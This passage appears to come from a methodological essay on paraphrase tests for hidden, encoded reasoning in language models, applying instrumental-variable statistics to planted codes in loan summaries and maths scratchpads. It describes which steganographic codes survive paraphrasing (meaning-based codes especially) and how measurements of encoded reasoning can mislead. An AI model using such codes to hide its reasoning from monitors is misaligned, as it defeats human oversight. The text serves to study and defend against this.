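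For this decoder, 50% looks like a better choice of no-signal accuracy than 70%. Every summary in its training data contained a perfectly reliable code, so it could succeed without learning anything about finances. With one of the word-choice codes, it also scored only 50% after the milder paraphrase. A no-signal accuracy of 70% would imply that 167% of those summaries lost their code, which is impossible.

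Running the same decoder on summaries that never contained a code would be a more direct check, but it could still mislead, because the right no-signal accuracy can depend on how the paraphraser broke the code. If the paraphraser picks list styles at random, a decoder that relies on list styles will still use them and score 50%. If the paraphraser removes lists altogether, the decoder might use the finances instead and score higher.

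The fractions in this table assume a no-signal accuracy of 50%:

| Code | Accuracy after milder paraphrase | Fraction broken | Accuracy after stronger paraphrase | Fraction broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting A | 100% | 0 | 61% | 0.78 |
| Formatting B | 96% | 0.08 | 74% | 0.52 |
| Word choice A | 84% | 0.32 | 38% | above 1 |
| Word choice B | 50% | 1.00 | 52% | 0.96 |
| Meaning A | 100% | 0 | 95% | 0.10 |
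| Meaning B | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |

(The entry "above 1" comes from an accuracy below chance, which the all-or-nothing model can't produce.)

With the milder paraphraser, the fraction broken ranges from 0 to 1 across the six codes. Dividing the gap of about 1.4 points in Roger's experiment by this fraction gives 1.4 points for word choice B, 4.4 for word choice A, and 17.5 for formatting B. The other three codes give no estimate because their fraction is zero.

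The six fractions average 23%, close to Roger's floor of 20%, but four of them are below that floor, including those for both formatting codes. The floor may not apply here, because loan summaries are a different kind of text from Roger's maths scratchpads.

Roger set that floor by inspecting paraphrases, but the amount of visible change is a poor guide to whether a code survives. Anwar and colleagues measured the share of two-word sequences in each paraphrase that were absent from the original. With the milder paraphraser, the share was 43% for formatting A and 42% for word choice B, yet formatting A survived in every summary and word choice B in none. The summaries with meaning B changed the most, at 54%, and kept their code. So a prompt that leads to less copying, like Anthropic's newer one, doesn't necessarily break more codes.

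### Codes that a faithful paraphrase has to keep

The two meaning codes survived almost intact even under the stronger paraphraser, which replaced more than two-thirds of the two-word sequences in those summaries. Like the ordinary sentences that carry data in Sheffield and colleagues' example, these summaries hold the signal in their meaning. A faithful paraphrase keeps that meaning, so the fraction it breaks is zero by construction. A paraphraser could raise that fraction only by being less faithful, which would also remove legitimate reasoning.

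Maths scratchpads probably offer fewer opportunities for codes like these than loan summaries do, since a summary writer can choose which facts to stress and how to interpret them. Anwar and colleagues suggest that scratchpads still offer some, because the choice of which approach to try first could be a signal. Nobody has measured how much a reasoning model could convey this way. A paraphrase test would miss this kind of signal, and multiplying the test's result by a correction factor would not account for it.

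### Borrowing the fraction from another experiment

Applying the fraction measured on a planted code to an unknown code means taking the ratio's numerator from one experiment and its denominator from another. Economists have done this since the early 1990s. In *The Effect of Age at School Entry on Educational Attainment*, Angrist and Krueger (1990) studied whether compulsory schooling laws link the age at which children start school to how much education they get. Such laws typically require students to stay in school until a particular birthday, so a child who starts older can leave with less schooling.

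Angrist and Krueger explain that no large data set recorded both the school starting age and the final education of the same people. They used the 1960 Census to work out when one cohort of children had started school, and the 1980 Census to find how much education that cohort eventually got. Both censuses also recorded quarter of birth, so they could estimate its effect on starting age from the first and its effect on education from the second, then combine the two estimates.

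The method, published in 1992, is called two-sample instrumental-variable estimation. An instrument, such as quarter of birth or the offer of a seminar, shifts the treatment and affects the outcome only through the treatment. In a paraphrase test, the instrument is paraphrasing. One sample contains texts from the model under test and shows how paraphrasing affects accuracy. The other contains texts with a planted code and shows how often paraphrasing breaks that code.

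Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Two-Sample Instrumental Variable Analyses using Heterogeneous Samples*, worked out what the ratio means when the two samples differ. Write π(unknown) for the share of texts in which paraphrasing breaks the unknown code, and π(planted) for the share in which it breaks the planted one. Under exclusion and monotonicity, the drop is again the fraction broken times the complier effect, or π(unknown) × C. So:

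δ / π(planted) = C × π(unknown) / π(planted)

Suppose breaking the unknown code lowers the score by 10 points, but the code is as robust as formatting B, so the milder paraphraser breaks it in only 8% of texts. The average score then drops by 0.8 points. Researchers who had planted word choice A, which breaks in 32% of texts, would divide by 0.32 and report 2.5 points, a quarter of the true figure. Using the planted code's fraction can't change the sign of the estimate, because both fractions are positive, but it can make the size wrong by any factor.

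The two parts of the ratio can come from separate samples if both are random samples of the same population, which is the simplest sufficient condition *Data Integration in Causal Inference* (2021) gives. Angrist and Krueger came close to meeting this condition because their two censuses covered the same cohort. *Two-Sample IV* (2026) also covers samples from different populations, as long as the instrument affects the treatment in the same way in both. When the treatment is all-or-nothing, as in this use of a planted code, Zhao and colleagues add that the unobserved characteristics that determine how each unit responds must have the same distribution in the two samples.

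For a paraphrase test, this requires the same paraphraser and prompt, the same kind of text, and a planted code that breaks as often as the unknown one. Researchers can meet the first two requirements by planting their code in scratchpads from the model they are testing and using the same paraphraser throughout. They can't check the third, because nobody can observe what happened to the unknown code. Zhao and colleagues likewise call their own condition untestable, because one of their two samples contains no record of the treatment.

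More data doesn't help if this condition fails. In one of their simulations, the two samples differed only in how widely the unobserved characteristics varied. With 1,000 observations in each sample, 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect about 90% of the time. With 20,000, they contained it only 71% of the time, because the intervals had narrowed around the wrong value.

Using the fraction measured on a planted code could overstate or understate the complier effect. Anwar and colleagues caution that their model learned its codes from explicit examples, and that codes which arise in reinforcement learning may be less sharply defined and easier to break. The effect would then be overstated. But a code that arises in training might also combine several kinds of signal, which would make it harder to remove than any of the six planted codes, and the effect would be understated.

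### Planting codes stronger than a model would learn

One way around the problem is to plant codes so robust that any code a model learned would be easier to break. Roger and Greenblatt (2023) did this in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, the first systematic attempt to measure how much hidden information paraphrasing removes. They hid random bit strings in answers to general instructions and maths questions, had GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrase the answers, and tried to recover the strings. Their encoders had an advantage over a model writing normally because they were programs that could call language models any number of times.

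"Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning" reports how much hidden information survives paraphrasing in bits. For example, a 30-bit string that survives intact one time in twenty counts as a little over one bit. Paraphrasing almost always reduced the hidden information to less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text.

The study is now of historical interest because its strongest encoder used the GPT-4 of 2023, and current models are far more capable and write far longer reasoning. Roger and Greenblatt acknowledged that advanced models with long reinforcement learning runs might find codes that human designers would not. In the loan experiment, the signal in the meaning codes survived paraphrasing completely.

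Their unit, bits per kilobyte, is also hard to use in the division. Bits measure how much information remains, whereas π is the share of texts in which the code no longer works, and a little information can have a large effect. In the loan task, a single bit raises the decoder's accuracy from 50% to 100%, so three bits per kilobyte would be plenty if the model needed to remember only one thing.

### Comparing two readers of the same text

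Anwar and colleagues propose to measure hidden information without relying on a paraphraser to remove it. Before normalisation, their steganographic gap between the Receiver, which can read the code, and the Sentinel, which can't, is a difference in percentage points:

gap = (Receiver's accuracy with the text − Receiver's accuracy without it) − (Sentinel's accuracy with the text − Sentinel's accuracy without it)

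If the two models are equally accurate without the text, the gap is the difference in their accuracy with it. Strictly, each accuracy should be the best that a model of that type could achieve, which researchers have to approximate with prompts or training.

In the loan experiment, the Receiver is the decoder. The Sentinel learned the same task from 1,500 uncoded summaries and scored 68% on new uncoded summaries, close to the 70% ceiling. The table gives its accuracy on the original coded summaries and the gap in percentage points before and after paraphrasing.

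| Code | Sentinel's accuracy | Gap, originals | Gap, milder paraphrase | Gap, stronger paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting A | 48% | 52 | 51 | 13 |
| Formatting B | 66% | 34 | 29 | 8 |
| Word choice A | 73% | 28 | 12 | −32 |
| Word choice B | 74% | 27 | −23 | −21 |
| Meaning A | 52% | 48 | 47 | 42 |
| Meaning B | 72% | 28 | 29 | 30 |

On the original summaries, the gap was between 27 and 52 points for every code, including the two meaning codes that paraphrasing barely affected, which is an advantage over the paraphrase test. The gap also behaved as expected in other experiments. In a separate coin-tracking task, it was close to zero when the same model served as both Receiver and Sentinel. In a cipher experiment, it rose as the researchers enciphered more of the text.

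The last two columns show how to use the gap to check a paraphraser. If paraphrasing removes a code, the Receiver loses its advantage and the gap should fall to zero. If the gap stays the same, as with meaning B, the code has survived. Anwar and colleagues argue that this is a better test than the decoder's accuracy alone, because a paraphrase that loses useful content should worsen both readers' performance.

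It doesn't solve the problem with the no-signal accuracy, however. With the stronger paraphraser, the gap for formatting B fell from 34 points to 8, so the paraphraser removed 26/34, or 76%, of the Receiver's advantage. Because the Sentinel's accuracy hardly changed, this is effectively the earlier formula with the Sentinel's 66% as the no-signal accuracy. The same 1,000 summaries have now produced estimates of 52%, 76% and 87%.

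The Sentinel's accuracy is the right baseline only if the Receiver would match it after losing the code, and the decoder in this experiment would not. With word choice B, the milder paraphraser reduced the decoder to guessing, with 50% accuracy, while the Sentinel could still use the finances, which is enough to make the gap negative.

### Finding a well-matched Sentinel

A positive gap shows that the Receiver gets more out of the text than the Sentinel does. This could be because the text contains a code, or because the Sentinel is a worse reader. Anwar and colleagues give a simple mathematical example in which the text is a noisy clue to a yes-or-no answer and contains no code. A Receiver that interprets the clue as well as possible is right 69% of the time, and a Sentinel that always gives the same answer is right 50% of the time, so the gap is 19 points.

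Something similar happened with formatting A, where the Sentinel scored only 48%. The coded summaries were long and analytical, while the Sentinel had learned from short bullet lists. It responded to the unfamiliar style by accepting nearly everyone. When the researchers asked it to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose to 65%, which reduced the gap from 52 points to about 35.

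The same fix did nothing for meaning A, where the Sentinel had scored 52%. The researchers found that this code adds misleading information to some summaries, and that the Receiver has learned to ignore this information. They concluded that the large gap was real. That seems right, but they worked it out afterwards, and they had designed the code themselves. With an unknown code, it would be much harder to tell whether the Sentinel was misled or badly matched.

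A developer testing a new reasoning model would have to find a Sentinel that is just as good at maths but can't read the code. The base model is an obvious candidate, but it lacks the new model's reasoning training, so it might benefit less from a scratchpad even if it were all in plain English. A later checkpoint would be closer in ability but might have learned part of the code. Some evidence suggests that related models can share a code without any training in it. When Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher, Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 showed smaller gaps than Sentinels based on the more advanced GPT-5. They suggest that models from the same family can partly decode each other's text, though the newer model's stricter safeguards could also explain the difference.

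The gap also depends on how much the Sentinel can reason. In the coin-tracking task, it shrank as the researchers let the Sentinel reason more, because the Sentinel increasingly worked out the code itself. Anwar and colleagues suggest comparing several Sentinels of different ability. If the gap persists with very capable ones, a code is a more likely explanation than a difference in skill.

A team with a well-matched Sentinel could use the gap on the model's original scratchpads to measure the code's contribution directly, at least for that task. It would not need to paraphrase anything or divide by π. The gap is therefore better seen as an alternative to the division than as a way to obtain π.

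### When the fraction is small or noisy

Even if the planted code breaks as often as the unknown one, researchers have only an estimate of π, and dividing by an estimate with sampling error is unreliable when π is small. If the true fraction is 0.08 and the standard error is 0.05, the estimate could easily be 0.02 or 0.16. Dividing a 4-point drop by these gives 200 points or 25. The estimate of π could even be negative, which would reverse the sign of the answer.

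The conventional method for a ratio, where the two parts come from separate experiments, is to calculate this standard error:

SE = √(SE(δ)² + (δ/π)² × SE(π)²) / π

There is no term for the correlation between the two errors because independent samples have independent errors. *Comparing Two-Sample IV Estimators under Weak Instruments* (2026) also uses this property. If the drop is 4 points with a standard error of 1, and the fraction is 0.40 with a standard error of 0.10, the ratio is 10 points, with a standard error of 3.5 and a conventional 95% interval of 3.1 to 16.9.

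This treats the ratio as if its errors followed a bell curve, which they don't. An overestimate of π pulls the ratio down a little, while an equally large underestimate pushes it up a lot. The Anderson–Rubin method, which dates from 1949, avoids the problem by never dividing. It takes each possible effect b in turn and asks whether the data are consistent with it. If the true effect is b, then δ − b × π should be zero apart from noise, so researchers calculate:

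t = (δ − b × π) / √(SE(δ)² + b² × SE(π)²)

The 95% interval consists of every b for which t lies between −1.96 and 1.96. Outside economics, the same calculation for a ratio of two averages is usually called Fieller's interval. *Instrumental Variables* describes this approach as having good properties even when the instrument barely shifts the treatment, which corresponds to a small π.

In the example, the Anderson–Rubin interval runs from 4.6 to 21.7 points. Both ends are higher than those of the conventional interval. The upper end, which matters most to someone worried about encoded reasoning, is higher by almost 5 points.

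The difference is much greater if the fraction is 0.08 with a standard error of 0.05, and the drop is still 4 points with a standard error of 1. The ratio is now 50 points. The conventional interval runs from −16 to 116, which includes zero even though the drop itself is four standard errors away from zero. The Anderson–Rubin interval starts at 17.5 and has no upper limit. (The formula also allows effects below −217 points, which are impossible for an accuracy.)

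The missing upper limit is correct, because the data can't rule out that π is zero, and if paraphrasing never breaks the code, the code could contribute any amount. *One Instrument to Rule Them All* (Angrist and Kolesár, 2021) explains that this happens whenever the estimate of π is less than about two standard errors from zero. *A statistician's guide to weak-instrument-robust inference in instrumental variables regression* (2025) points out that conventional intervals are always finite, so they can't show when the data provide no upper limit.

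Angrist and Kolesár nonetheless consider conventional intervals fairly safe in economics. They show that a 95% interval will contain the truth at least 90% of the time, however small π is, provided that the correlation between the error in π and the error in δ − b × π, with b set to the true effect, stays below about 0.76 in absolute value. In the three well-known studies they examine, this correlation never exceeds 0.47.

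That reassurance doesn't apply when the fraction π is borrowed from a separate sample. The size of the correlation then depends on how much of the noise comes from π, and it approaches 1 when π is the main source. It is 0.71 with the estimates from the first example and 0.93 with those from the second. Researchers who divide by a small, noisy fraction should therefore use the Anderson–Rubin interval.

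Noise in the measured fraction also introduces bias. Zhao and colleagues note that two-sample estimates tend to be too close to zero when the instrument has only a weak effect on the treatment. In a paraphrase test, this bias would make encoded reasoning look less important than it is.

Discarding planted codes with small or uncertain fractions, and keeping those that give a stable ratio, is a poor way to avoid these problems. Angrist and Kolesár found that similar screening in economics, where researchers keep only studies with a strong instrument, makes bias worse and confidence intervals misleading. The only screening they recommend is requiring the estimate to have the expected sign. Screening planted codes would also discard exactly those that survive paraphrasing.

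Sampling error is easy to reduce. With 1,000 summaries, the decoder's 84% accuracy for word choice A has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the fraction of 0.32 has a standard error of 0.02. When Anwar and colleagues repeated the experiment with three random seeds, the accuracies for that code varied more, with a standard deviation of 5 points, or 0.10 in the fraction.

The differences between codes are far larger. Under the milder paraphraser, the six fractions average 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.40. If an unknown code is like one more draw from this set, the Anderson–Rubin interval for its contribution has no upper limit, however precisely researchers measure the drop. The method assumes a normal distribution, which the six values don't resemble, but a better model wouldn't solve the problem. Three of the six fractions are zero, and if the unknown code resembles those, a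 drop of any size, including none, is compatible with the code providing most of the reasoning's benefit.

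## Monotonicity: can paraphrasing strengthen or reverse a signal?

Measuring π with a planted code assumes that a paraphrase either breaks the code or leaves it intact. One code in the loan experiment from *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* doesn't fit that assumption. After the stronger paraphrase, the decoder made the right decision only 38% of the time, whereas a decoder that had merely lost the signal should do no worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

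Dividing by the fraction broken relies on monotonicity, the assumption that paraphrasing never repairs or strengthens a code. Imbens and Angrist showed that a valid instrument isn't enough to identify any meaningful average effect. Researchers must also restrict how the instrument moves people in and out of treatment, usually by assuming monotonicity.

### Four types of text

Let D(1) be 1 if a text's code is broken after paraphrasing and 0 if it works, and let D(0) be the same for the comparison condition, usually the original text. Monotonicity requires D(1) ≥ D(0) for every text, the same inequality that *Mendelian Randomization Methods for Causal Inference* (2025) gives for people. The two values sort texts into four types, whose names come from trials:

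| Type | In a trial | Code in comparison condition | Code after paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complier | Takes the treatment only if assigned to it | Works | Broken |
| Never-taker | Never takes it | Works | Works |
| Always-taker | Takes it either way | Broken | Broken |
| Defier | Takes it only if not assigned to it | Broken | Works |

A never-taker is a text whose code survives paraphrasing, or one that never had a code to break. Monotonicity rules out defiers.

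Monotonicity holds by design in the basic paraphrase test. The untouched texts keep their codes, so D(0) is 0 for every text and D(1) can't be lower. There are therefore no always-takers and no defiers. This is an advantage over many studies in economics. *Tolerating defiance?* (De Chaisemartin, 2017) gives the example of studies that compare defendants who happened to get a strict judge with those who got a lenient one. A judge who is lenient on average may still be harsher than the strict judge towards wealthy defendants, which makes those defendants defiers.

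### What defiers do to the ratio

Write p_c and p_d for the shares of compliers and defiers, and τ_c and τ_d for the average effect of breaking the code in each group. Paraphrasing lowers accuracy among the compliers, but raises it among the defiers if their codes were useful. The drop is therefore p_c × τ_c − p_d × τ_d. The measured fraction broken is also a difference, p_c − p_d, because the paraphrase breaks some codes and repairs others. Dividing one by the other gives:

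δ/π = (p_c × τ_c − p_d × τ_d) / (p_c − p_d)

Suppose half of the texts are compliers, with an effect of 6 points, and a tenth are defiers, with an effect of 20. The compliers add 3 points to the drop and the defiers subtract 2, which leaves 1 point. Dividing that point by 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 gives a ratio of 2.5 points, less than half the code's average effect in either group.

The ratio could also have the wrong sign. If the code contributed 40 points for the defiers, the drop would be 3 − 4 = −1 point and the ratio would be −2.5. Researchers would conclude that breaking the code helps the model, even though it hurts both groups.

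### Comparing two paraphrasers

Monotonicity is no longer guaranteed when researchers compare a mild paraphraser with an aggressive one. They do this because any rewriting may disturb a model a little, and using the mild paraphrase as the baseline should cancel some of that disturbance. But a defier is then any text whose code breaks under the mild paraphraser and survives the aggressive one.

For formatting B, the planted code that uses numbered or dashed lists, the milder paraphraser broke 8% of the codes and the stronger one broke 52%. The difference is 44 percentage points, but we can't tell from these totals how much the two sets overlap. If the stronger paraphraser broke every code that the milder one did, there are no defiers. If the two were independent, about 4% of the summaries (8% × 48%) are defiers, and in any case the share can't exceed 8%.

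*Partial Identification under Imperfect Compliance via Cross-World Correlation Restriction* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this overlap by the correlation between D(0) and D(1). Given the two totals, the correlation determines the shares of all four types, and it reaches its highest possible value under monotonicity. Nobody can observe the correlation in a trial, but researchers with a planted code can run both paraphrasers on the same texts and count the defiers.

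Defiers don't bias the ratio if they arise by chance. Both paraphrasers sampled their words at random, so a list might have lost its numbering in one rewrite and kept it in the other by luck. Defiers of this sort have the same average effect as compliers, so the ratio still gives that effect. With 48% compliers, 4% defiers and an effect of 10 points in both groups, the drop is 4.4 points, and dividing by 0.44 (the difference between the two shares) gives 10.

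The danger arises when paraphrasers change different features. For the code that uses active or passive voice, the milder paraphraser broke essentially every instance and the "stronger" one broke 96%. The gap is within sampling error, but the second paraphraser is clearly not stronger for this code. If a model encoded reasoning in voice on its hardest problems and in list styles elsewhere, the texts whose code only the milder paraphraser breaks could be the ones where the code matters most.

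### When the paraphrase is easier to use

In the distillation form of the test, the unparaphrased condition can also be a flawed baseline. Anwar and colleagues point out that the copy trained on the original scratchpads may never learn the code, so it can't use the encoded reasoning even without paraphrasing. If the paraphraser then happens to write out the hidden steps in plain words, the copy trained on the paraphrases can learn from them, and every such text is a defier.

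One of their experiments shows that a paraphraser can strengthen a signal. A model had learned to track coin flips with code words, writing "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. A paraphraser trained to make these traces as useful to a reader that didn't know the code as they were to the model learned to write "Heads" and "Tails" instead. The original traces raised the reader's accuracy by 3.5 points. After paraphrasing, the gain was 48 points, nearly as much as the model's own gain of 51.

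In a distillation test, a paraphraser like this could produce a negative drop. A copy trained on the paraphrases would do better than one trained on the originals because the original reasoning was so heavily encoded, and a researcher who looked only for a positive drop would report that nothing was wrong. I doubt this happens often by accident, because a second paraphraser, trained without the reward for helping the outside reader, left the code words in place. Roger's comparison of the copy with the model that wrote the scratchpads also offers some protection.

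### The code that fell to 38%

In word choice A, the code behind the 38% result, summaries of English applicants always use the word "employment" and never "job", and summaries of Welsh applicants do the opposite.

Neither chance nor a decoder that always gives the same answer can explain the 38% accuracy. A decoder that rejected everyone would score 38% if 62% of the applicants should have been accepted, but the researchers generated half their summaries from English applicants and half from Welsh applicants, so about half should have been accepted. With formatting A, the Sentinel accepted nearly everyone and scored 48%, about what a balanced set would give. The 38% is also too far from 50% to be chance, because the standard error with 1,000 summaries is about 1.5 points and the result barely changed across three training runs.

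Anwar and colleagues attribute the fall to the paraphraser damaging the decoder's comprehension, but that would only explain a fall to 50%. For the decoder to be wrong 62% of the time, something in the text must still correlate with nationality and lead it to the wrong answer. The Sentinel, which relies on the applicant's finances, scored about 70% on the same paraphrases, so the summaries were still readable.

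Reversal is the more natural explanation. The stronger prompt told the paraphraser to choose its vocabulary independently of the original. A language model following that instruction is likely to avoid the original word, and the obvious substitute for "employment" is "job". In one published example, the original uses "employment" throughout, while the paraphrase drops it and refers to the applicant's "present job". Another example keeps "employment", so the swap isn't universal. The researchers chose both examples to illustrate damaged content, so the examples can't show how common swaps are. Counting the two words in all 1,000 paraphrases would measure that, and swapping them by hand in unparaphrased summaries would test whether the decoder's output depends on them.

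The accuracy gives a rough minimum for the share of summaries in which the code is reversed. Suppose the decoder is always right when the code works, always wrong when it is reversed, and right half the time when it is absent. An accuracy of 38% then means that the share of summaries with reversed codes is 24 percentage points higher than the share with working codes. So between 24% and 62% of summaries have reversed codes.

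### Why a wrong signal costs more than a missing one

In the loan task, erasing the code lowers the decoder's accuracy from 100% to 50%, while reversing it lowers accuracy to 0%. The gap between erasing and reversing may be even larger for a reasoning model, because it can often make up for a missing list marker by redoing the step, but a wrong marker gives it no cue to do so.

A reversed code isn't a defier, because paraphrasing has still moved it away from working. The problem is that "broken" now covers two conditions with different costs. (In a comparison of two paraphrasers, it can produce something very like a defier. If the milder one reverses a code and the stronger one merely erases it, the stronger one improves accuracy.)

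The earlier formula for the fraction broken counts every reversed code twice, because a reversed code lowers the decoder's accuracy twice as much as an erased one. This is why word choice A scored above 1, at 62/50 = 1.24. It also makes the figure for the milder paraphraser ambiguous, since the decoder's 84% accuracy could mean that 32% of the codes were erased (the assumption used in the earlier table), that 16% were reversed, or some mixture of the two.

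Counting reversed texts twice gives the right estimate when reversing the code hurts the model under test twice as much as erasing it. Suppose a paraphraser erases the code in 40% of the texts and reverses it in 10%, so the formula gives 0.4 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.6. If the model loses 10 points when the code is missing and 20 when it is reversed, the overall drop is 4 + 2 = 6 points, and dividing by 0.6 gives 10. But suppose the model usually recovers from a missing code, losing only 2 points, and still loses 20 from a reversed one. The drop is then 2.8 points, and dividing by 0.6 gives 4.7, more than twice the 2 points the model would lose if the code were erased everywhere. For someone worried about encoded reasoning, overestimating its contribution is at least the more cautious error.

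In the distillation form, reversal has nearly the opposite effect. As Roger conceded, a consistent swap would remove nothing, because the copy can learn the reversed link instead. Word choice A was only partly swapped, but a reader who flipped the decoder's answers would still be right 62% of the time. By the same formula, the paraphraser destroyed 76% of that code's value to a new learner, rather than 124%.

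### Keeping the ratio when there are some defiers

De Chaisemartin shows that the ratio can still be an average effect for a real group under a weaker condition. The compliers must include a subgroup that is as large as the defiers and has the same average effect. The two then cancel out, and the ratio is the average effect for the remaining compliers, whom he calls "surviving-compliers".

In the earlier example, the compliers are 50% of the texts and average 6 points, while the defiers are 10% and average 20. Suppose the code is worth 20 points in a group of compliers that also makes up 10% of all texts. This group cancels out the defiers. The remaining compliers, 40% of all texts, must average 2.5 points for the compliers as a whole to average 6, so the 2.5 that looked meaningless is their true average. If the code were worth exactly 6 points in every complier, no such group would exist,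 and no subset of the compliers would average 2.5.

When each outcome is either right or wrong, the condition holds if the defiers' effect has the same sign as the ratio. That seems plausible for a paraphrase test with a positive drop, because a working code should usually help. But this is less reassuring for a safety researcher, because the compliers that cancel out in the example are the ones that rely most on the code, and nobody can tell from the data which texts they are.

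Another approach is to ask how many defiers it would take to change the conclusion. *Randomization inference for stepped-wedge designs with noncompliance* (2025) does this for a trial of palliative care, varying both the ratio of defiers to compliers, γ, and the effect among defiers. Rearranging the formula for δ/π gives:

τ_c = (1 − γ) × δ/π + γ × τ_d

(The paper prints a minus sign before the last term, which is equivalent if the defiers' effect means the effect of being assigned to the treatment rather than receiving it.) With γ = 0.2 and a defier effect of 20 points, the ratio of 2.5 becomes 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 20 = 6, the compliers' true average. A planted code can provide a value for γ, but only for that code. The effect among defiers is still a guess, so it makes sense to try a range of values.

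Some newer methods estimate an effect with defiers present by making a different assumption. Dahl, Huber and Mellace (2017), in *It's never too LATE*, recover separate effects for compliers and defiers under a local form of monotonicity, in which both types can exist but not at the same values of the outcome. This is a strong assumption when the only outcomes are right and wrong. *Toggling the Defiers to Relax Monotonicity* (2026) uses two instruments, one of which produces more compliers and fewer defiers than the other. Suppose one pair of paraphrasers gives 50% compliers and 5% defiers, and another gives 40% and 10%. If the effect is 6 points for compliers and 20 for defiers, the drops are 2 and 0.4 points, and the net fractions (compliers minus defiers) are 0.45 and 0.30. Dividing the difference in drops by the difference in net fractions gives 1.6/0.15 = 10.7 points, which lies between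 the two groups' effects. For an unknown code, though, researchers would have to assume, without being able to check, that the complier and defier shares moved in opposite directions.

Tian and colleagues give bounds that need no assumption about the defiers' effect. For right-or-wrong outcomes, the complier effect must lie between (δ − p_d)/(π + p_d) and (δ + p_d)/(π + p_d). If there are no defiers, both bounds equal δ/π. The sign of the complier effect is certain whenever the share of defiers, p_d, is smaller than the drop, δ.

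They apply their method to a study that randomly sent doctors letters encouraging flu vaccination. The letters raised vaccination from 19% to 31% of patients and lowered flu-related hospitalisation from 9.3% to 7.8%, so the ratio of these changes implies that vaccination cut hospitalisation among compliers by 12.5 percentage points. Without assuming monotonicity, the effect could be anything from a 41-point reduction to a 5-point increase. The data also failed a check on monotonicity. If the letters never discouraged vaccination, they should not have raised the share of all patients who were unvaccinated and hospitalised, or the share who were unvaccinated and not hospitalised. They also should not have lowered the share who were vaccinated and hospitalised, or the share who were vaccinated and not hospitalised. At least one of these shares moved in the direction that monotonicity rules out.

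When the drop is small, even a small share of defiers makes the complier effect hard to pin down. If the two paraphrasers acted independently on a code like formatting B, about 4% of the texts would be defiers. A drop of 4.4 points would then put the complier effect between about 1 and 17 points. With a drop of 1.4 points, the size of Roger's gap, the range would be −5 to 11, so researchers couldn't be sure that breaking the code hurts performance.

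## Exclusion: does paraphrasing hurt only by breaking the signal?

A paraphraser that scrambles a model's list markers may also round off a number, omit a step, or write in a style that is hard for the model to continue. If those changes lower accuracy, exclusion fails because part of the drop doesn't come from breaking a code.

Call that part the side effect, γ. (This is unrelated to the γ in the palliative care study, which was the ratio of defiers to compliers.) To keep the formula short, suppose the code is worth as much in the texts where it survives as in those where it breaks, so that the complier effect and the full-erasure effect are both τ. Then:

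1. In a text whose code survives, the drop is γ rather than zero.
2. In a text whose code breaks, the drop is τ + γ.
3. The overall drop is therefore δ = π × (τ + γ) + (1 − π) × γ = πτ + γ.
4. Dividing by the fraction broken gives δ/π = τ + γ/π.

If the side effect differs between the two groups of texts, the formula still holds with γ as the overall average.

Dividing by π makes sense for the code's effect, which shows up in only a share π of the texts. But the side effect γ is already an average over all the texts, so dividing it by π inflates it. With Roger's floor of 20%, each point of side effect adds five points to the estimate, and collecting more data doesn't reduce this error.

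If 1 point of Roger's 1.4-point gap was a side effect of paraphrasing, the code contributes (1.4 − 1)/0.2 = 2 points rather than 7. If paraphrasing instead improved the text by 1 point, γ is −1 and the code contributes (1.4 + 1)/0.2 = 12 points. So even if Roger is right about the 20%, five times the gap is an upper limit only if paraphrasing doesn't improve the text. It might, since language models often tidy up text without being asked.

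### Altered facts

The clearest measurement of a side effect of paraphrasing comes from the loan summaries in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*. The Sentinel, the reader that relies on an applicant's finances, judged 2,000 summaries that had never contained a code, so any real fall in its accuracy after paraphrasing is a side effect. It was right 69% of the time with the originals, 67% after the milder paraphraser and 66% after the stronger one. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1 point, so the 3-point fall is about two standard errors from zero, and the 2-point fall could easily be noise.

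Accuracy also fell more on applicants the Sentinel should have rejected than it did on average. After the stronger paraphrase, it dropped from 67% to 59% on those applicants, but rose from 71% to 74% on those the Sentinel should have accepted. Anwar and colleagues found that the paraphraser was obscuring unfavourable details. It changed "$11,457" to "more than $11,000", or left the figure out. It also relabelled annual expenses of $18,742 as monthly, a twelvefold error, and changed 12 years to "a decade and a half".

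They also had a language model compare 100 summaries for each code with their paraphrases. It found damaged content in 3% of the milder paraphrases and 16% of the stronger ones. For the stronger paraphraser, the rate ranged from 12% for the two formatting codes to 24% for word choice A. The judge was the same base model that wrote the paraphrases, so it may have overlooked the kinds of error it tends to make.

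Roger's published samples contain similar slips. In the cosecant problem, the paraphrase has "This is wrong" after a correct answer and gives the sine of 30 degrees as "about" one half, when it is exactly one half. A model trained on thousands of such texts may learn to distrust correct results, although the small gap in Roger's experiment suggests that this did little harm.

If a maths test had a 3-point side effect like the Sentinel's and no encoded reasoning, dividing by 0.2 would give an estimate of 15 points of encoded reasoning.

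### Interruption, style and length

When paraphrasing is done at inference time, the interruption alone can lower the model's score. In an exploratory experiment, Roger asked the model to split its thoughts into marked blocks, without paraphrasing anything, and its score on MATH fell by 7 points. This drop from formatting alone is as large as Roger's estimate for all of the encoded reasoning. Dividing it by 0.2 would give 35 points, more than half of the gain from having a chain of thought.

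A commenter suggested that a little fine-tuning might get the model used to the interruptions. Roger sketched two ways to do this. The first is to fine-tune on scratchpads that are split into blocks but otherwise unchanged before running the test. This should keep the blocks themselves from hurting performance, but the paraphraser's style would still be unfamiliar. The second is to also paraphrase the first few blocks of each training scratchpad, which would make the style familiar too. But the model might then learn a paraphrased version of its code, which the test would no longer break.

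Style affects performance even when the facts stay the same. The Sentinel's 17-point gain from restating the formatting A summaries in its own style is a rough measure of how much an unfamiliar style can lower performance.

Paraphrasing also changes the text's length. On average, the milder paraphraser's summaries were 0.97 to 1.14 times as long as the originals, depending on the code, and the stronger one's were 0.90 to 1.32 times as long. A longer text lets the model do more computation before it answers, but the extra computation alone probably does little for maths, since counting to 3,000 did not help Roger's model much. Shortening is more worrying, because a paraphraser that cuts a repeated check may remove useful reasoning. Roger's length filter limits this, but a paraphraser can still drop one crucial line from a long scratchpad.

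### Text that is harder to learn from

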